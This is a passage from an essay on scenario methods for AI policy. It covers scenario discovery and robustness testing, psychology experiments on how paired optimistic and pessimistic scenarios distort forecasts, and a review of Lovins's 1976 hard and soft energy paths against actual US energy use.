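In a hypothetical example, an analyst tests a policy of compulsory audits against 1,000 futures, and the policy fails in 100 of them. The algorithm returns three boxes, each inside the one before.

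| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to five developers | 250 | 90 | 90% | 36% |
| The leader is also less than two months ahead | 75 | 60 | 60% | 80% |
| The government also has fewer than 100 inspectors | 40 | 38 | 38% | 95% |

The widest box contains nearly every failure, but the policy works in most of the futures inside it. The policy almost always fails in the narrowest box, which leaves out 62 of the 100 failures. The analyst might choose the middle box, call it Close Race, and run the algorithm again on the futures outside it to see whether the other 40 failures have a different cause. A pair of scenarios with one developer in one and 200 in the other would have fallen outside all three boxes.

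The usual algorithm is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. It starts with a box that contains every run and repeatedly removes the thin slice whose removal most raises density. Kwakkel points out that PRIM therefore optimises only one of the three goals, and that the analyst has to deal with the other two afterwards. The trade-off can be severe on real data. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, reanalyses the 882 runs from Bryant and Lempert's paper, of which 89 are cases of interest. The first box has a density of 100 per cent but a coverage of only 51 per cent, so nearly half of the cases of interest fall outside it.

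The density of 80 per cent is a share of the runs, and the analyst decided how to spread those runs over the possible futures, so it is not the chance that audits will fail in a close race.

### How the choice of futures changes the result

In the audit example, about a quarter of the runs have between two and five developers. That is roughly the share an analyst would get by drawing numbers from 1 to 200 on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2 developers to 20 counts as much as going from 10 to 100. If the analyst instead drew every whole number from 1 to 200 equally often, only 2 per cent of the runs would have two to five developers. Audits would then fail in about 2 per cent of all runs instead of 10, assuming the failure rates inside and outside that range stayed the same. A rival policy that failed in 5 per cent of runs under both methods would therefore look better than audits under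 the logarithmic method and worse under the other.

Quinn and colleagues (2020) found a problem of this kind in a study of hundreds of people and organisations with rights to water from the Upper Colorado River. Analysts often start by treating all combinations of uncertain factors as equally likely, an approach they call scenario-neutral. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, Quinn's team compared four experimental designs, based on projections of the future climate, reconstructions of the distant past, or conditions over the past century. The team's conclusions about which users would run short and which factors planners should monitor differed starkly between designs. The team recommended testing several competing views of the future, since nobody knows which is the most plausible.

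Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, concludes that there is no strictly neutral way to explore a complex problem. Someone who replaces two written scenarios with 10,000 model runs still has to choose a range for each factor and decide which factors vary together. Because these choices are written down as numbers, readers can inspect them more easily than an author's imagination, but can also more easily mistake them for facts.

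Other research suggests that rankings of policies can be more stable than their scores. In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) used a standard imaginary problem in which a town must decide how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Releasing less costs money, but releasing too much can push the lake past a tipping point. They tested 4,611 plans in 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios, 18,000 scenarios in all. Some sets covered the possible futures evenly, some ran from the best conditions to the worst, and some clustered around four distinct futures.

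Changing the type of set often changed a plan's robustness score by more than 10 per cent. The clustered sets differed most from the others, probably because they could miss the points at which the lake suddenly gets worse. Yet the plans usually stayed in much the same order, and the number of scenarios in a set made little difference. For AI policy, these results would be more reassuring to a government that only wants to know which option is best than to one that requires a minimum score. A policy that scores 6.2 with one set of scenarios and 5.6 with another can be the best option both times but pass a threshold of 6 only with the first set.

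This result doesn't show that two scenarios are enough, though, because even the smallest sets had 20. The plans had also all been optimised for the same reference future, so they were variations on one kind of policy, unlike an agreement to restrict open-weight models and a programme to fund them. McPhail and colleagues expect their specific results to depend on the case, and they cite a study of airport planning by Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau in which the ranking of plans did change. A fixed plan beat an adaptable one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but the adaptable plan won when they covered a wide range. A government choosing between a fixed AI law and one it can adjust faces a similar choice.

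The rule for scoring robustness can matter too. In their earlier comparison of rules, McPhail and colleagues kept the scenarios fixed and tried different rules on three water problems: 72 plans in 125 scenarios for Adelaide's water supply, 19 plans in 28 scenarios for Lake Como in Italy, and 11 plans in 3,000 scenarios for flood protection on an imaginary Dutch river. Two rules almost always ranked the plans similarly if they combined the scores in the same way, as two kinds of average do, but usually not if they combined them differently. To test how firm a result is, an analyst should therefore change both the scenarios and the rule.

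### Choosing a few scenarios from many

Few people will read more than a handful of scenarios, so researchers have looked for ways to choose them well. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) start with a large number of computer-generated scenarios and look for a small set that both exposes a policy's weaknesses and covers very different futures. Scenarios chosen only to expose weaknesses may all describe versions of the same disaster, while a merely diverse set may contain nothing that threatens the policy.

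Authors who write scenarios by hand can also check how varied they are. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) examined an existing set of storylines for climate research and found that it was less diverse than it could have been. They warn of two common faults, keeping every scenario close to business as usual and arbitrarily mixing cautious scenarios with extreme ones. Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015) devised a method, with software, that picks a small set, as diverse as possible, from the combinations left after a morphological analysis. The method allows for disagreement about how to define the factors, and a research partnership has used it for regional scenarios about food and the environment.

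A simpler aim is to make sure that every two-way combination appears somewhere. With six uncertainties there are 15 ways to choose two of them and four ways to set each two, which makes 60 combinations. Two scenarios can show at most 30. Six can show all 60, for example like this:

| Story | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
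| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 2 | High | High | High | Low | Low | High |
| 3 | High | High | Low | High | Low | Low |
| 4 | High | Low | High | Low | High | Low |
| 5 | Low | High | Low | High | High | High |
| 6 | Low | Low | High | High | High | High |

Stories 2 and 3 contain the combination missing from GO-Science's set, very capable AI that is widely distributed. Story 4 is hard to believe because AI replaces many workers even though few organisations use it, so an author would have to adjust the design. The design also has six stories, the same number of scenarios that Wack came to regret giving Shell's managers.

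Scenarios that differ in more ways also make results harder to explain, so an author who can include only two has to choose between covering a wider range of futures and isolating the cause of a policy's failure.

### AI policies in explicit models

Some researchers have begun to test AI policies with models, mostly in economics. *Managing AI's Economic Future*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), comes closest to the full method. It analyses thousands of possible futures to examine how governments can manage automation so that the economy keeps growing without making wealth much more unequal, while the United States and China compete. Economists have modelled growth, wages and the ownership of capital for decades, which makes the exercise reasonable even if the numbers are uncertain.

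Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare policies in three successive worlds. At first AI is a tool that people use, then it fully automates some essential tasks, and finally it automates all of them. Income comes from physical capital (which includes computers and robots), human thinking and AI. In simplified form, inequality is

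π_K² × σ²_K + π_H² × σ²_H + π_AI² × σ²_AI + terms for overlapping ownership

where each π is one source's share of total income and each σ² measures how unequally people own that source. While AI remains a tool, workers keep a stable share of income. Once AI can do everything, software is plentiful and the hardware that runs it is scarce, so the share going to physical capital rises towards 1 and the other terms shrink towards zero. Incomes then become about as unequal as the ownership of capital. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth.

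Growiec and his co-authors conclude that lasting reductions in inequality are most likely to come from giving everyone a share of capital, or from a basic income paid for by taxing it. Foresight Institute's Tool AI scenario includes capital dividend funds but rules out full automation, which is when such funds matter most according to the model. Readers of the scenario would therefore see the policy in a world where people need it less.

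However, the model is of little use for studying centralisation. It assumes that the concentration of AI ownership stays constant unless policy changes it. Growiec and colleagues also leave monopoly power and people's preferences unspecified because they want to compare broad mechanisms rather than make numerical predictions. The model therefore can't show whether a dividend fund would survive pressure from three companies that owned every data centre.

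On a much smaller scale, *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a single organisation that decides how much authority to give an AI. It tests a policy for making this decision in four conditions, where the AI's advice is degraded, noisy, improving or reliable. The policy gives the AI less authority when its behaviour deteriorates and more when the evidence for relying on it improves. The results are clear partly because the simulation's designers decided what "degraded" meant, whereas a real organisation might not notice that its AI had got worse.

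Even within economics, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) finds forecasts that run from stagnation to explosive growth, and traces the gap to three assumptions that people can already begin to test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (RAND, 2026) recommends asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how progress would change with the level of investment or with diplomatic conditions. The answers would help modellers, who need to know how one factor affects another more than they need a single date for AGI.

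No credible model can predict the effects of the main policies in the debate over centralised and decentralised AI. Nobody can calculate how far an agreement on open-weight models would reduce attacks, whether merging AI projects would make a coup more likely, or how much time researchers would need to align a superhuman AI. Hydrologists can check their equations against decades of measurements, but there has never been a superhuman AI or an international agreement to restrict model weights. An analyst could invent an equation and run it 10,000 times, but every run would depend on the same untested assumptions.

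People have recommended the method anyway. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments build a broad set of AI scenarios, list the capabilities each would require, and use robust decision making to choose among them. It notes that FEMA, the American emergency agency, already maps scenarios to capabilities on a national scale. Because the full list would cost far more than any government could afford, it prioritises capabilities that are valuable in many futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones. This seems sensible, and most of it would work with scenarios written and scored by hand.

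### What stories can include

Defenders of small scenario sets reply that the futures a model leaves out may matter more than the ones it adds. In *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on a leaked memo and a committee's 6–4 vote. In CFG's Decentralised Mayhem, volunteers write the agent software that a company had decided to withhold. A model with six inputs would contain neither event unless somebody had already thought of it. Stories also have to give people motives, so a reader can object that a president would never agree to a merger or that a company would never publish its best model.

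Reed, a modeller himself, gives this reply some support. He warns that analysts often assume their model is credible, although institutions can be extremely hard to represent, especially when they and the natural environment change together. But some institutions can be modelled. Hadjimichael, Quinn and Reed (2021), in *Evaluating the consistency of inferred multi-actor vulnerabilities to agricultural water shortages*, simulated 338 water users in the Upper Colorado basin under the region's legal rule that the oldest rights get their water first. They ran 1,000 combinations of conditions ten times each, simulating 105 years per run. They also tested informal agreements to use less water in a drought. In one trial, these gave a city supplier about 10 per cent relief in its worst drought, enough water for 5,000 households.

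Water law is easier to model than the politics of AI because it consists of written rules about measurable quantities. The Colorado study also found that users with similar rights could suffer very different shortages, for different reasons. Reed notes that this was sometimes true even of neighbouring farmers. A storyteller would probably have missed these differences, and a scenario in which "farmers" run short of water would hide them. An AI scenario in which "small businesses" suffer cyber-attacks might hide similar differences.

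The two approaches can also work together. In *Exploratory Modeling for Understanding Water Scarcity in Coupled Human-Natural Systems*, Hadjimichael (2026) moves from many model runs to storylines about what happens to different groups of people. Where no model exists, analysts can still explore many combinations. RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* describes two experiments. One began with an untested model, and the other with only a list of conditions that came from a single analyst and a group brainstorming session.

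AI policymakers could try something similar now. In July 2026, Partnership on AI brought 46 leaders from AI laboratories, trade unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington for its *Planning for More Than One Future* workshop, to consider two very different AI futures and look for actions worth taking in either. Such a group could also score one of its proposals in all 64 combinations of six uncertainties. At two minutes per combination, this would take a little over two hours, about as long as one of GO-Science's workshops. The scores would be guesses, but participants could look for clusters of low scores, as an algorithm does, and ask someone to write a third scenario about the worst cluster.

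## How reading contrasting scenarios changes people's judgement

When no model exists to score policies, they are scored by people who have just read a story about the future. Reading the story may change what they consider likely and how sure they are. Psychologists and management researchers have tested this, mostly on students and on much smaller questions than AI policy, such as how many phones a company will sell next week.

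### Why detail is persuasive

Adding an event to a story can't make the whole story more probable. For any two events *A* and *B*,

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) ≤ P(*A*)

If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Readers often find a story more likely as steps are added, because a cause makes its result easier to believe. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

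Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that professionals can also judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent and the second group's was 0.47 per cent. The second estimate should have been no higher than the first, because any future with both events includes the suspension.

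A story about AI could have the same effect. "A company plants secret loyalties in its AI and uses them to seize power" may well seem more likely than "a company seizes power", although it is only one of the ways that could happen. Adding a second scenario doesn't correct this, because it has causes and details of its own. Readers will probably find both written futures more credible, and the futures nobody wrote about less credible.

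People are less likely to rate a subset as more common than the whole group when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second. That share fell to 25 per cent when the questions asked how many men out of 100, and to 11 per cent when students also first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Officials could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures a company seizes power, and in how many of those it uses secret loyalties.

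### Probabilities that add up to too much

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried scenario exercises on experts in politics for his 2005 book on expert judgement. *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post about the book, quotes his description of how consultants ask clients to imagine a wider range of futures than usual and to write a full story about what could lead to each. Tetlock's experts found one future after another more believable, until the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The open-minded experts he called foxes, who forecast better than others in the rest of the book, were the most susceptible to this effect.

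Correcting the total afterwards doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an official gives the centralised world a 50 per cent chance, the decentralised world 30 per cent and everything else 20 per cent. After reading two vivid stories, the official raises the first two figures to 65 and 50, which add up to 115. Dividing both by 1.15 brings the total back to 100, at about 57 and 43, but leaves nothing for any other future. It would be better to give the official 100 points to divide among the two scenarios and "neither of these". Scenario training in a later forecasting tournament similarly taught people not to let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than one.

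### Whether scenarios reduce overconfidence

Advocates of scenarios usually claim that reading several makes people less confident in their judgements. That would be valuable, because people tend to be overconfident and to give ranges that are too narrow when estimating uncertain quantities.

The two best-known early experiments had conflicting results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast figures such as profit margins or market shares for strategic issues they had chosen themselves. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests lower confidence, but there was no control group, so they might have widened their ranges on a second attempt anyway. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group and asked psychology undergraduates to forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population five decades ahead. Students who had used one or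 more scenarios were more confident than those who had used none.

Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times*, noticed that across the conflicting results, confidence rose when researchers supplied the scenarios and fell when participants had to write their own. Perhaps people discover how little they know when they try to write a story, but don't notice the gaps when they read a finished one. This pattern comes from only a few studies, but it is discouraging for anyone who publishes AI scenarios to make readers more cautious, because those readers get finished stories.

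Scenarios may still improve judgement in other ways. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described in another way, for example as losses instead of gains. It also improved decision quality, as rated by the students themselves, more than traditional planning tools did. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, a laboratory study, people played a multi-round strategy game in which they had to change strategy to succeed. Analysing multiple scenarios helped them change by making them believe in a new strategy, but how much it helped depended on how well they had been doing.

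### Experts judging real investments

The most realistic evidence comes from American transport planning. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) examines three workshops about which roads, railways, ports and other infrastructure to build for the next 30 years. The participants were company executives, government planners and others chosen for their knowledge of the region, and they knew that the host agency would consider their views.

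Each expert first said which investments the agency should make and how confident they were. They then read one scenario and spent the morning discussing it with others who had read it. After judging the investments in that scenario, they answered the original questions again. In the afternoon they saw all the scenarios and heard how each investment had fared in them, then answered a third time.

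Confidence barely changed overall. Experts at an ocean port judged 15 investments before and after a workshop. Their average confidence was 81.1 per cent before and 81.4 per cent after, although 69 per cent of the individual judgements had changed. A workshop at a state transport department gave a similar result.

Experts at the port tended to change their judgements in the direction their scenario supported. When they changed their view of an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. When the investment was wasteful in their scenario, 69 per cent of the changes went against it. Experts who started out certain changed their minds much less often, revising 37 per cent of their judgements compared with 71 per cent overall.

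The study had no control group, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed if the experts had answered twice with no scenario in between. Even a one-step move on the seven-step confidence scale counted as a change. The measure of whether answers changed in the right direction is also partly circular, because an investment counted as useful if the experts in that scenario's group had voted for it. The researchers were therefore comparing experts' answers with a result that included their own votes.

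At the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose between more and less flexible ways of investing. After they had seen all the scenarios, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent. The share for the two most flexible options together rose from 20 to 34 per cent. This is the best evidence that contrasting scenarios change what experts want to do, and most advocates of scenarios would welcome the shift towards flexibility. However, the questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible, so some experts may have guessed what the organisers expected. The statistical tests also treated 351 recommendations as independent when they came from only 27 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

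The morning session suggests a risk for AI policy workshops, because GO-Science's stress-testing workshop also gives each group only one scenario. If AI officials react as the transport experts did, an hour on the centralised scenario would make them keener on policies that work in it. They would then have to agree on a joint table with colleagues who had spent the same hour becoming keener on different policies.

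### An experiment in which pairs made forecasts worse

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) report the clearest test of paired scenarios in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*. Their participants were 68 business students taking a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each student saw graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets over 20 weeks and forecast the next week's demand for each product. They also estimated the chance that demand would be within 5 per cent of their forecast, and decided how many of each product to make, up to a total of 750 units.

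One group saw only the graphs. A second group also read two short scenarios for each product, one mildly optimistic and one mildly pessimistic. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described good reviews and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part. A third group read more strongly worded versions.

The researchers generated the demand figures themselves. Each week's demand was 125 units plus or minus a random amount, so the best forecast was always 125.

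| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Average chance of meeting all demand for a product | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 44.9% | 665 |
| Mild pair | 24.3 | 42.2% | 628 |
| Strong pair | 23.4 | 42.6% | 643 |

The students who read scenarios made forecast errors about 40 per cent larger than those of students who did not. Commercial forecasting software, using only the graphs, had an average error of 10.7. The scenario groups also made worse production decisions. When the researchers substituted the software's forecasts for the students' own, and assumed that everyone had used the full 750 units, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The scenario groups therefore seem to have made worse decisions because their forecasts were less accurate.

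The pairs didn't reduce overconfidence either. The researchers worked out from each student's answers how much that student thought demand varied. In the steadier series, the true standard deviation of demand (a measure of the typical distance from the average) was 12.5 units, but the students' answers implied about 5, with or without scenarios. In the more erratic series it was 25, and their answers implied only 5 or 6.

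People looking at a graph tend to give too much weight to the last point. If the latest week was 20 units above average in one of the steadier series, students without scenarios typically forecast about 21 units too high, and students with scenarios about 30. Gönül, Goodwin and Önkal (2020), in *Why/when can scenarios be harmful for judgmental demand forecasts*, suggest that each scenario gave people a reason to treat a random movement as meaningful. If sales had just risen, the students would have attributed the rise to the good reviews and discounted the supplier dispute. If sales had just fallen, they would have done the opposite. The forecasts fit this explanation, though the researchers did not directly measure which scenario each student relied on.

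The students nevertheless liked the scenarios. On a scale from 1 to 5, the two groups rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting at 4.4 and 4.3. Organisers of AI workshops should therefore not take participants' enthusiasm as evidence that the scenarios improved their judgement.

This experiment shows that an opposing story fails to cancel out a misleading one, even when people read both on the same page. It doesn't show that scenarios always mislead people, because a real supplier dispute might reduce sales, whereas demand in the experiment depended only on a formula. The stories therefore contained no useful information, and any student who took them seriously was bound to do worse.

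In AI policy, recent news could have the same effect as the last point on the graph. Soon after a Chinese company publishes a powerful open-weight model, readers of a pair of scenarios may find the decentralised story convincing and treat the centralised one as out of date. Some of that would be sensible, since a major release is evidence about the future, unlike a random rise in phone sales. But the story could lead readers to give the release too much weight.

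### How the second story changes the first

In policy tests, people usually assume that a scenario is true and say what would follow. In principle, their answers should not depend on which other scenarios they have read, because each describes a separate world.

*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments in which participants forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, assuming a particular scenario came true. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts. Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2020) explain in *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* that best-case forecasts were higher when people had also seen the worst case, and worst-case forecasts were lower when they had also seen the best case. People were also more confident in a forecast when they had seen both scenarios.

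No one has shown that readers exaggerate the contrast between centralised and decentralised AI scenarios, neither of which is simply a best or worst case. If they do, they will imagine the centralised world as more centralised, and the decentralised world as more chaotic, than the scenarios describe. They will then exaggerate the difference between a policy's scores in the two worlds, so some robust policies will look contingent.

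If different groups score the two scenarios, one group may be harsher than the other. If everyone scores both, the contrast may distort the second set of scores, and also the first if people can go back and change them. A workshop can deal with both problems by giving half the participants the centralised scenario first and the other half the decentralised one, and collecting their scores before they see the second scenario. The first scores are then free of any contrast, and the organisers can check whether people score a scenario differently when they read it second.

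The wording of the stories may also matter. Önkal and colleagues gave 118 people graphs, a computer's forecasts and a single scenario for each of 18 products. Both the scenario's outlook and the strength of its wording affected people's forecasts. Each participant then worked with a partner who had read the opposite kind of scenario, and the two agreed on a joint forecast. These joint forecasts depended on the combination of strong and mild wording in the optimistic and pessimistic stories. In the experiment with 68 students, however, strong and mild pairs had much the same effect. Writers who want a fair comparison should probably still avoid pairing a dramatic story with a restrained one.

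### Readers with a stake in the outcome

People who want one future to happen may ignore a scenario about the other. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 99 students when they would finish a piece of coursework. Some first wrote a best-case and a worst-case story about it, in one order or the other, and the rest wrote nothing. Writing the stories made no significant difference to the predictions. On average, the students expected to finish 1.8 days before the deadline but finished 0.7 days before it. One student predicted missing the deadline, and 15 missed it. The dates in the worst-case stories were closer to the actual finishing dates than those in the best-case stories, but the students' final predictions followed the best case.

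The results differed when people predicted someone else's future. In a further experiment, 98 students each wrote a story about completing their own tax return. The researchers told them whether to make the story optimistic (the return is posted on 2 April) or pessimistic (it is posted on 30 April, the deadline), and whether to make it plausible. The writers then predicted when they would really post their return. Another 98 students each read one of these stories and predicted when its writer would post the return.

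| Story | Writers' average prediction (days before deadline) | Readers' average prediction (days before deadline) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic and plausible | 19.5 | 24.3 |
| Optimistic and implausible | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Pessimistic and plausible | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Pessimistic and implausible | 15.8 | 9.3 |

The readers had seen the writers' instructions, so they knew that the researchers had chosen both the date and the mood of the story, but their predictions still followed the story. Where the true date was known, readers of optimistic stories predicted 20 days before the deadline when the real average was 11, and readers of pessimistic stories predicted 6 when it was 13. This casts doubt on the usual disclaimer that scenarios are not predictions, because readers may still use a story to predict even when they fully understand where it came from. However, these readers knew nothing else about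 the person, which makes their reliance on the story more reasonable.

An official with no strong view about AI may resemble these readers, while someone who runs an open-source project or works for a leading AI company may resemble the writers. The comparison is uncertain, because people have more control over their coursework than over the structure of an industry. Newby-Clark and colleagues mention a 1978 study in which imagining Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election changed people's forecasts of the result, even when they opposed the candidate they imagined winning.

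Asking people to argue against themselves may work better than giving them an opposing story. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Both sides normally rate the evidence they like as stronger, and telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help. They became much more even-handed when the researchers told them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had gone the other way. Studies that asked people to list reasons have had less consistent results. In one experiment from 1980, people became less overconfident after listing reasons for and against their answers, but a second experiment by the same researchers did not reproduce this result. Reasons against an answer had more effect than reasons for it.

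A reader of paired AI scenarios could use the same technique. Someone who dismisses the crime wave in the decentralised story because it depends on one clever group of hackers should ask whether they accepted the centralised story's abuse of power, which depended on one ruthless executive.

### What nobody has tested on AI scenarios

No published experiment appears to have compared people who read both a centralised and a decentralised AI scenario with people who read only one, or neither. Among the recent AI exercises, CFR's survey gave experts no stories to read first, while the health department's project and Partnership on AI's workshop used scenarios for planning. We can learn from these exercises what participants thought, but not how reading scenarios affected their judgement.

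The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. It needs four groups, who would read the centralised story, the decentralised story, both or neither. About 175 people in each group, or 700 in all, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fairly small difference (0.3 standard deviations) between any two groups. Participants would estimate the probability of each world and of "neither", and score a few specific policies. They would answer again a month later, since Phadnis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how long the effect of scenarios lasts. Officials and company staff should take part as well as students, because having a stake in the outcome may change how people answer.

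Until someone runs it, it is safest to keep prediction separate from the search for weaknesses in a policy. These experiments give no sign that reading a finished pair makes people better at estimating a quantity or a probability, and in the most direct test it made students worse. A department that needs to know how likely a centralised future is should collect estimates before anyone reads the scenarios, from people who write down reasons for and against. The scenarios are better suited to a facilitated discussion among experts who already know the subject and have to choose between a fixed commitment and one they can adjust. Even for that use, the evidence comes from 27 transport experts, with no control group.

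## The record of centralised and decentralised scenarios in energy policy

People have argued for fifty years about whether energy policy should rely on a few large power stations or on many small sources. Some of the dates in their scenarios have now passed, so those scenarios can be compared with what happened, which is not yet possible for AI scenarios set in 2035.

### Lovins's hard and soft paths

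Amory Lovins, a physicist who worked for Friends of the Earth, published *Energy Strategy* (1976) three years after the Arab oil embargo. He described two paths that the United States could follow over the next 50 years. The "hard" path continued existing policy, with 450 to 800 nuclear reactors and 500 to 800 huge coal-fired power stations by 2000. On the "soft" path, the country would use energy much more efficiently and move to small renewable sources, burning coal more cleanly during the transition.

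Much of Lovins's case was about waste. A power station turns three units of fuel into roughly one unit of electricity and two of waste heat. That loss is acceptable for lighting or electronics, but he thought it absurd for heating a room, which needs to be only tens of degrees warmer than the air outside. Insulation and a rooftop solar collector could keep the room warm with far less fuel.

Americans were then using about 75 quads of energy a year (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units), and most official projections for 2000 ran from 130 to 170. Simard (1978), in *A Critique of Amory Lovins' Soft Energy Path*, puts the hard path at 160 quads in 2000 and the soft path at 95. The actual figure was 98.8, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2017). The soft path was therefore about 4 per cent too low and the hard path 62 per cent too high.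 (The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) revises the total to 96.7, almost entirely because of a lower figure for renewables. That makes the soft path look slightly better still.)

Lovins did much worse on where the energy would come from.

| Source | Soft path for 2000 (quads) | Actual use in 2000 (quads) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | 22.6 | −2.4 |
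| Oil and gas | 35 | 62.1 | +27.1 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 7.9 | +7.9 |
| Renewables | 35 | 6.1 | −28.9 |
| Total (actual includes some imported electricity) | 95 | 98.8 | +3.8 |

The errors for the four sources add up to about 66 quads, two-thirds of all the energy the country used, but they almost cancelled out. Even the 6.1 quads of renewables make the soft path look closer to the outcome than it was, since nearly half came from hydroelectric dams, which Lovins had left out of his sketch as a minor and fairly constant source.

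The hard path's sources were wrong too, as the United States had only just over 100 reactors in 2000. The country ended up with demand close to the soft path's and a smaller version of the hard path's supply. Neither path described this combination, because Lovins had changed demand and supply together. Energy use fell from 78.1 quads in 1980 to 76.4 in 1985. A planner who believed that the two paths covered all the possibilities could have concluded from this that the soft path was under way, and expected a boom in renewables that was still decades off.

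### How much credit the demand figure deserves

Forty years later, *A trip down the soft energy path* cited a scholarly review which found that Lovins's article was the only one of dozens of studies from the mid-1970s to foresee total energy use in 2000 accurately. But the article itself mentions a similar estimate, 101 to 126 quads, from the Institute for Energy Analysis at Oak Ridge, which thought the lower end more likely. Official projections were also falling quickly. By 1978 one of the groups that Simard consulted had collected estimates averaging 118.8 quads, none of them as high as 160. The hard path fairly represented official thinking in 1976, but it soon became an easy scenario to argue against.

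Lovins has a reasonable explanation for the shortfall in renewables. The soft path assumed "aggressive support" for them, but he says federal policy was largely hostile for 32 of the next 40 years. He says renewables took off in about 2010, roughly 35 years late. He also admits that he, like most experts, wrongly thought natural gas was scarce. Federal law barred power stations from using it between 1978 and 1987, so they burned more coal.

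A scenario does not fail because nobody carried out its policies. But if that excuses the supply figures, it also makes it harder to credit his reasoning for the demand figure, because some of the policies he wanted on demand were not carried out either. New cars and light trucks became less efficient after 1987 and took 22 years to recover. The United States used 56 per cent less energy per dollar of output in 2015 than in 1975. Better technology was surely part of the reason, and a change in what the economy produced may be another. One of Simard's consultants pointed out that differences in the mix of goods and services explained about half the gap in energy use per unit of output between the United States and five other industrial countries.

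The soft path ran to 2025, so we can now compare its last year with actual energy use. Lovins expected total energy use to decline after 2000, and reviewers at the University of California, Davis, put his figure for 2025 at 63 quads, which they called exceptionally low. Actual use was 96.3 quads, almost exactly the same as in 2000 under the same accounting. Lovins had pictured renewables meeting virtually all needs by then, but they supplied about 9 per cent.

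He called his figures illustrative and told readers it was enough to ask which path they preferred up to 2000. But anyone who cites the 2000 total as proof of his foresight should also cite the 2025 total.

### Whether the country had to choose

Lovins called the two paths mutually exclusive because, he argued, they compete for money, skills and political attention, and each creates institutions and habits that make the other harder to adopt. He did not mean that a country could not have both solar collectors and nuclear reactors. President Ford's energy programme for 1976 to 1985 would have cost over $1 trillion. Lovins calculated that the new plants alone would have taken about three-quarters of the country's net private investment, when energy had recently needed only a quarter, leaving little for insulating houses.

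All three groups of consultants rejected the claim that the hard and soft paths were mutually exclusive. The Energy Research Group wrote that hard and soft technologies "can and must co-exist". Donovan, Hamester and Rattien expected a mixture of the best features of both, and thought that a complete commitment to either would require an unprecedented social consensus. The Davis group regretted that Lovins had dismissed combinations before anyone had examined them, since large and small technologies might work well together. Their client, the federal government's nuclear research division, had an obvious interest in the answer, but the Davis group was sympathetic to much of what Lovins said. Petr Beckmann, an electrical engineer and a much harsher critic, argued that if soft sources were as good as Lovins promised, Lovins could simply wait for them to take over.

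Lovins later replied that events had "unfortunately" proved him right, because hard and soft technologies compete every day for market share and political influence. This supports a weaker claim than the one he made in 1976. Competing technologies can coexist for decades, and in 2015 the United States got about 10 per cent of its energy from renewables and 9 per cent from nuclear power. However, the long delay in adopting renewables fits his view that commitment to one path slows the other.

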